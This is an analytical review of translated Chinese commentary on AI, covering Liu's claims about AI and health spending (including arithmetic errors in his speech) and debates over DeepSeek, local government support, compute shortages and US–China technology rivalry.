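Liu's case for AI starts from the cost of information. Doctors must decide on a treatment without knowing exactly what is wrong or whether it will work for a particular patient, and AI can make it cheaper to find out. But his productivity evidence comes from customer service, where an AI assistant helped staff resolve 15 per cent more issues an hour. His medical examples, protein structures and new antibiotics, are scientific discoveries and don't show that a visit to the doctor will cost less.

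Liu's most direct evidence on cost in the speech is an estimate, attributed to Harvard economists, that AI could cut US health spending by 5 to 10 per cent within five years. *AI's Potential and Challenges in Health Care* (Cohen, 2026) cites the same range from a report by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation. The estimate assumes that hospitals, doctors and insurers adopt technology that already exists.

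Even the full saving would only delay the rise in health care's share of the economy. Liu reports that from 1980 to 2022 US health spending grew by 7.4 per cent a year and the economy by 5.4 per cent, so health care's share rose by about 1.9 per cent a year. At that pace, a one-off saving of 5 to 10 per cent would offset roughly three to six years of growth in the share. To slow that growth permanently, AI would have to make health care more productive every year.

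Liu's long-range forecasts also look too high. If the same trend continued, the US share would rise from 18 or 19 per cent to about 30 per cent by 2050, the figure he cites. But Brookings' *Why is spending on health care slowing?* notes that US health spending has been below official projections almost every year since the early 2010s. In 2024 it was nearly $1 trillion lower than the government had expected in 2010. Liu warns that China's share could rise from 7 to 20 per cent by 2050, but at the American pace it would reach only about 11 per cent.

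AI can save hospitals time, but so far it may be raising American medical costs. Axios' *AI makes care even less affordable* (2026) reports that the consulting firm PwC predicts a 9 per cent rise in medical costs in employer health plans in 2027. One of the largest causes is AI software that helps doctors and hospitals document care more thoroughly, since fuller records can justify larger bills.

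In June 2026 Liu suggested that some AI-assisted care should cost more. Pekingnology's *What AI Can—and Cannot—Fix in Chinese Healthcare* (2026) translates interviews in which he argues that AI will help most in clinics and poor areas that lack experienced doctors. In his example, a general practitioner charges 100 yuan and a top specialist charges 500. With AI, the general practitioner might approach the specialist's standard and charge 300. Liu calls this a Pareto improvement, a change in which some people gain and nobody loses. A patient who would otherwise have paid 500 yuan would gain, but one who needed only the 100-yuan visit would pay three times as much. Liu does expect some patients to save on tests.

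### Checking Liu's speech against the Chinese

Liu's speech is useful practice in checking a translation because readers can find some of its errors with a calculator. He gives annual growth rates and total increases for American prices from 1948 to 2022. At 3.5% a year, consumer prices would have multiplied by about 13 over those 74 years, but Liu's figure is 10. The gap is much wider for medical prices.

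| US prices, 1948–2022 | Annual growth in speech | Total rise in speech | Rise implied by that growth | Growth needed for stated rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 3.5% | 10 times | 13 times | 3.2% |
| Surgical services | 5.5% | 33 times | 53 times | 4.8% |
| Hospital services | 8.4% | 120 times | 391 times | 6.7% |

Changing the number of years wouldn't fix the errors, because each row would need a different number. Whether "10 times" describes the increase or the final price makes little difference, since it changes each figure by only one. The speech also describes 1998 to 2018 as "30 years".

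The translators didn't introduce these mistakes. A booklet from Peking University's National School of Development (2026) prints the speech in Chinese with the same three totals and the same "30年" (30 years). It says the speakers did not individually confirm the texts. Liu may have misspoken, or whoever prepared the transcript may have made the errors. Liu reviewed and revised Pekingnology's translation of his 2026 interviews, so it is a safer source for his exact views.

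The translators also changed some details. The Chinese original cites a 2024 report by 美国经济研究局, literally the "US Bureau of Economic Research", which probably means the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The English names the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a government statistics agency, so a reader looking for the report would probably search in the wrong place. The original also says that customer service staff with AI had a success rate "as high as 15 per cent", which would be very low. The translators changed this, without a note, to a 15 per cent rise in issues resolved per hour, which makes more sense.

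Other figures in the speech were reasonable when Liu gave it but are now out of date. He counted 40 major AI models from the United States and 15 from China in 2024, and put private AI investment that year at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. His figure for AI adoption, at most 12 per cent in manufacturing, information and health care, comes from a 2024 report.

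## Translations on DeepSeek and US–China technology rivalry

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, that started in 2023 as a subsidiary of a hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that seemed to perform about as well as leading American ones, reportedly cost far less to train, and was free for anyone to download and adapt. Some Chinese local governments soon published reflections on why their own regions had not produced such a company, and a debate followed about how much credit Hangzhou's officials deserved.

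In *Lu Ming on the lesson for local govts from DeepSeek's emergence*, Lu Ming, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, advises other cities to copy Hangzhou's restraint rather than its choice of industry. Lu published the piece on 18 February in the newspaper *21st Century Business Herald*, and The East is Read translated it.

### Lu Ming's case for "letting go"

Lu starts by distinguishing catching up from leading. A country that is catching up can learn from what richer countries have already done. At the frontier, nobody knows which ideas will work, and entrepreneurs find out by trying things and failing. Lu uses DeepSeek as his example, writing that most people had believed a lack of computing power was holding AI back, but the bottleneck turned out to be algorithms. Since few people foresaw this, he concludes that governments can't plan innovation.

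He then explains why the company appeared in Hangzhou. The city set out to become a centre of the digital economy early this century, and the growth of Alibaba, the e-commerce group, attracted other technology companies. Shanghai's skilled workers are nearby, and Zhejiang has wealthy private entrepreneurs who are willing to take risks. According to Lu, the city government invests in companies while they are small and then stays out of their daily business, which is what he means by "letting go". He says officials elsewhere also want innovation, but some don't give companies enough freedom.

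Hangzhou is also cheaper than Beijing, Shanghai or Shenzhen, which Lu blames on those cities' policies. Their residency rules keep people out, which raises wages, and their limits on building land raise house prices. Both make it more expensive to run a new company. He wants large cities to admit more people and build more homes.

Lu favours large cities because he thinks new ideas often come from chance conversations, which are more likely where many people live close together. He therefore wants planners to provide cafés and other meeting places as well as laboratories. Ideas also build on skills a place already has. Shenzhen's drone industry, for instance, drew on experience with the light materials in badminton rackets and fishing rods. He thinks small cities don't need an AI industry and can innovate in other ways, as Xinjiang has by raising sea fish in water from salt lakes.

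In their introduction, the editors explain that Lu has long argued for expanding China's biggest cities, against prevailing worries about urban problems and calls for balanced regional development. DeepSeek was therefore a new example of a view he already held. The editors also mention that he and a few other economists met China's premier in 2023. But they describe Hangzhou's approach as "non-interventionist" and leave out the city's investments in young companies, so someone who read only the introduction would think Lu more opposed to government involvement than he is.

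### Did local government incubate DeepSeek?

Lu credits Hangzhou's twenty-year digital strategy but insists that governments can't plan innovation. The two claims are compatible if officials can create good conditions without choosing the products. But then restraint isn't the only lesson for other cities, because Hangzhou spent two decades building an industry before DeepSeek arrived.

His argument about costs is also weaker than it looks. He names Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou as China's most vibrant centres of innovation, but three of these are the expensive cities he says are losing competitiveness. These three may be declining from a high level, but he gives no figures to show it.

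The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, published an article arguing the opposite, that local governments incubated DeepSeek and other Chinese startups. The article traces Hangzhou's success to 2003, when Xi Jinping, then Zhejiang's party secretary, launched a strategy that emphasised digital technology. Later provincial reforms made it easier to start a business, and industrial parks offered companies cheap land, lower rents and tax breaks. Game Science, a video game studio, moved part of its operations to one of these parks in 2018, and its founder cited local policy as a key reason.

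There is much less evidence about DeepSeek itself. The Diplomat notes that the company is in a district with tens of thousands of startups and several industrial parks, but identifies no subsidy or investment it received. Lu doesn't show that officials held back from interfering with DeepSeek either. The company's parent is a hedge fund, so it may have needed little from the city.

The Diplomat also suggests that releasing more land, as Lu advises, would do little for startups if large companies kept getting it. Shenzhen has an eighth of Hangzhou's area and has given most of its industrial land to a few large companies. The carmaker BYD won a plot of more than a million square metres in the first auction of 2024.

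Studies of the wider industry partly support both sides. MERICS (2025) found that Chinese companies making AI models and applications get less direct state support than those working on underlying technology such as chips, though they benefit from an "enabling environment". This fits Lu's account fairly well. But *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's AI policy institute HAI, concludes that government support played a substantial role in the success of China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, though it was not the only cause.

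Huang, another Chinese scholar, gives local officials a bigger role. In *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, translated by the newsletter Sinification, he calls their "entrepreneurial spirit" key to AI. He wants government departments and state-affiliated companies to create demand for AI products, which would encourage businesses to improve them. Huang is mainly concerned with turning existing technology into products, while Lu asks where breakthroughs come from. Both could be right, because an official who can't predict the next algorithm may still know that a hospital needs better software.

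### The province's own commentary

Three weeks before Lu's article, Zhejiang's Communist Party publicity department published its own view on its WeChat blog. Zichen Wang introduced a translation in Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025). He pointed out that the blog exists to shape public opinion, and that officials wrote the piece during the Lunar New Year holiday, when official reactions were hard to find. The piece is good evidence of how one province's officials wanted people to see DeepSeek in the first days, but not of a settled national position.

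Surprisingly, the officials claim no credit for the province. They praise the company's young staff, more than half of whom were reportedly born after 1995, and its work with partners such as Tencent Cloud. They want people to move more easily between universities and companies, and leading companies to have more control over resources for innovation. Lu would presumably welcome the freer movement but might doubt the focus on leading companies, since in his view nobody knows which company will make the next breakthrough.

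The United States matters far more in this commentary than in Lu's article. The officials write that export restrictions denied DeepSeek the best chips, so it found a way to match American performance with weaker ones. They conclude that no barrier can stop China's technological progress. They also tell Chinese readers not to swing between boasting that the country is "light-years ahead" and despairing that it is decades behind.

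The commentary is a poor source on the technology. It gives the cost of R1's initial training as $5.576 million, less than a tenth of what it says OpenAI spent on GPT-4o. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model on which it built R1. It is the estimated cost of renting chips for V3's final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, so comparing it with an American company's whole AI budget is misleading. The officials also write that DeepSeek sorts data into categories before feeding it to the model. This may be a garbled description of "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model to process each piece of text.

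### Was computing power the bottleneck?

Chinese companies were still short of computing power in 2026, although better algorithms could seem to have made chips much less important when Lu wrote, less than a month after R1's release. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the industry was working around the shortage that summer. *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (ETO, 2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, reports that large companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's B300 chips despite US export controls on them. These purchases suggest that better algorithms alone would not have met the companies' needs.

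Despite the shortage, Chinese companies remain close to the frontier. Luong (2026) credits their openness in *Two Loops*, a paper published by the commission that advises the US Congress on China's economy. Many publish their models, which other developers adopt and adapt, and this helps the original companies improve. Lu is right that a good laboratory can achieve a lot with limited hardware.

He mistakenly treats algorithms and computing power as alternatives. Suppose a new algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model. A company with 10,000 chips can then do what used to take 20,000. But if it publishes the algorithm, a competitor with 100,000 chips can do what used to take 200,000, and still has ten times as much computing power.

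The chip shortage may even have led to some of the better algorithms. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, writes in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that scarce chips probably encouraged many of the innovations Chinese developers have since shared. If that applies to DeepSeek, its success is evidence that computing power was a bottleneck, because the company had to find a way around it.

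American analysts disagree about how quickly China can make up the shortage with its own chips. A report from the House select committee on China states that Chinese factories still can't make frontier AI chips in sufficient quantity or quality. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, expects them to be able to print millions of high-end processors for Huawei's AI chips in 2026, using older machines. Both documents call for tighter American controls, so neither is a neutral source. Their claims don't fully contradict each other, since millions of processors could still be too few or not good enough.

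### "Sputnik moment" or "Toyota moment"?

Western journalists called DeepSeek's rise a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. In the same book introduction where he describes two phases of job loss, Cai objects that the phrase carries Cold War thinking. He considers "David versus Goliath", but seems to prefer "Toyota moment", suggested by a *Financial Times* reader. Toyota changed the car industry by making reliable cars more cheaply, and Cai thinks DeepSeek's "small yet refined" approach does something similar for AI.

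Cai denies that competition in AI is zero-sum. He argues that if many companies offer cheap models, the smartphones that deliver them to users become more valuable, so an American company such as Apple can profit from a Chinese advance. He also says AI might help poorer countries catch up, as globalisation did from the 1990s, or leave them further behind, as the Industrial Revolution did. He believes the outcome depends partly on China, and that China has to stay at the forefront of the technology to help them.

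The Toyota comparison is less comforting than Cai suggests. In *Unlike the US, China is not trying to shut out the future*, one of his many columns that the newsletter carried in 2025, CCG president Henry Wang argues that protection failed against the Japanese competition of the 1970s and 1980s. He writes that foreign-owned carmakers now dominate most parts of the American market, and that American-owned ones have retreated to light trucks and SUVs, which tariffs protect. The column is mostly about electric cars and clean energy and mentions AI only in passing.

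Car buyers gained from Toyota even though Detroit lost, so the competition wasn't zero-sum. But a government may care less about the total gain than about who ends up ahead, especially in a technology with military uses. Cai's example of Apple doesn't address this concern.

### Rivals for a century, or at a distance

Mei Yonghong, an executive at the Chinese genomics company BGI and a former science ministry official, takes a much harder line. In October 2025 he set out his expectations for China's next five-year plan, and Jia introduced the translation. Mei (2025), in *Mei Yonghong on Scaling Discovery*, calls the race for scientific leadership "the contest of this century" for China and the United States. He considers the two countries natural rivals and thinks the separation of their science and technology will be hard to reverse. He writes that competition in AI now concerns "nations'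 fates" and quotes the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for unchallenged technological dominance.

Even so, Mei describes China as "still a follower" in large AI models, though advancing steadily. He also shares some of Lu's doubts about local government. He argues that competition among provinces, cities and counties has produced a "fiefdom economy" in which each builds more industrial capacity. Like Lu, he wants companies to lead innovation. But he admires huge coordinated projects such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and calls for large research teams, large datasets and a national effort to combine AI with biotechnology. Lu puts more faith in chance and in many people trying different things.

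Mei claims that China often advances faster in fields where foreign restrictions are tightest. This is partly true of chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast that domestic suppliers would hold half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But restrictions can help Chinese chipmakers while hurting Chinese companies that need the chips. Even a critic of current US policy accepts, in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, that it has slowed innovation at China's leading AI laboratories.

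Mei has a personal stake in the argument, since more state support for biological data and company-led research would presumably benefit his employer, BGI. Jia's introduction notes that BGI has become "a prime target" in the United States, and the source text comes from the WeChat blog of a think tank that BGI affiliates and other companies set up.

Da Wei, who directs a centre for international security at Tsinghua University, told a financial conference in Shanghai that he doesn't expect the US and Chinese economies to separate completely (The East is Read, *Transcript*, 2025). He uses "strategic decoupling" to mean that each country has stopped basing its long-term prosperity on a good relationship with the other. He thinks China has become more confident, partly because of technological breakthroughs. The best outcome he considers realistic is a cool and sometimes adversarial relationship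 that stays stable because the two countries depend on each other less.

China and the United States also compete for scientists. The East is Read's *China adds science funding for young global talents* (2025), an original report rather than a translation, reports that China's main science foundation opened an extra funding round on 30 July 2025 for researchers under 40 who had worked abroad, usually for at least three years. Successful applicants would receive one to three million yuan (about $140,000 to $418,000) over three years, and would have to resign from their foreign jobs and work full-time in China.

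The headline connects this to President Trump's cuts to American research. The foundation's announcement, as quoted in the post, doesn't mention the cuts, so the timing may be a coincidence. China had good reason to want its scientists back anyway. A 2023 American survey found that 83 per cent of Chinese-born researchers who earned science and technology doctorates in the United States between 2017 and 2019 were still there about five years later. China can also train talent at home, as DeepSeek shows. According to The Diplomat, all its core members graduated from top Chinese universities.

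These posts contain little about the dangers of AI. Three speakers at the Shanghai conference raised them. The American economist Jeffrey Sachs listed AI among technologies with serious "ungoverned risks", the former US diplomat Sarah Beran named AI safety as a problem for flexible groups of countries to tackle, and the European investment strategist Monica Defend wanted countries to recognise AI's risks jointly. Da spoke about preventing and managing crises between China and the United States, but not about AI's part in them. Searches of The East is Read found no 2026 posts on chips, export controls, open models, AI governance or catastrophic AI risk.
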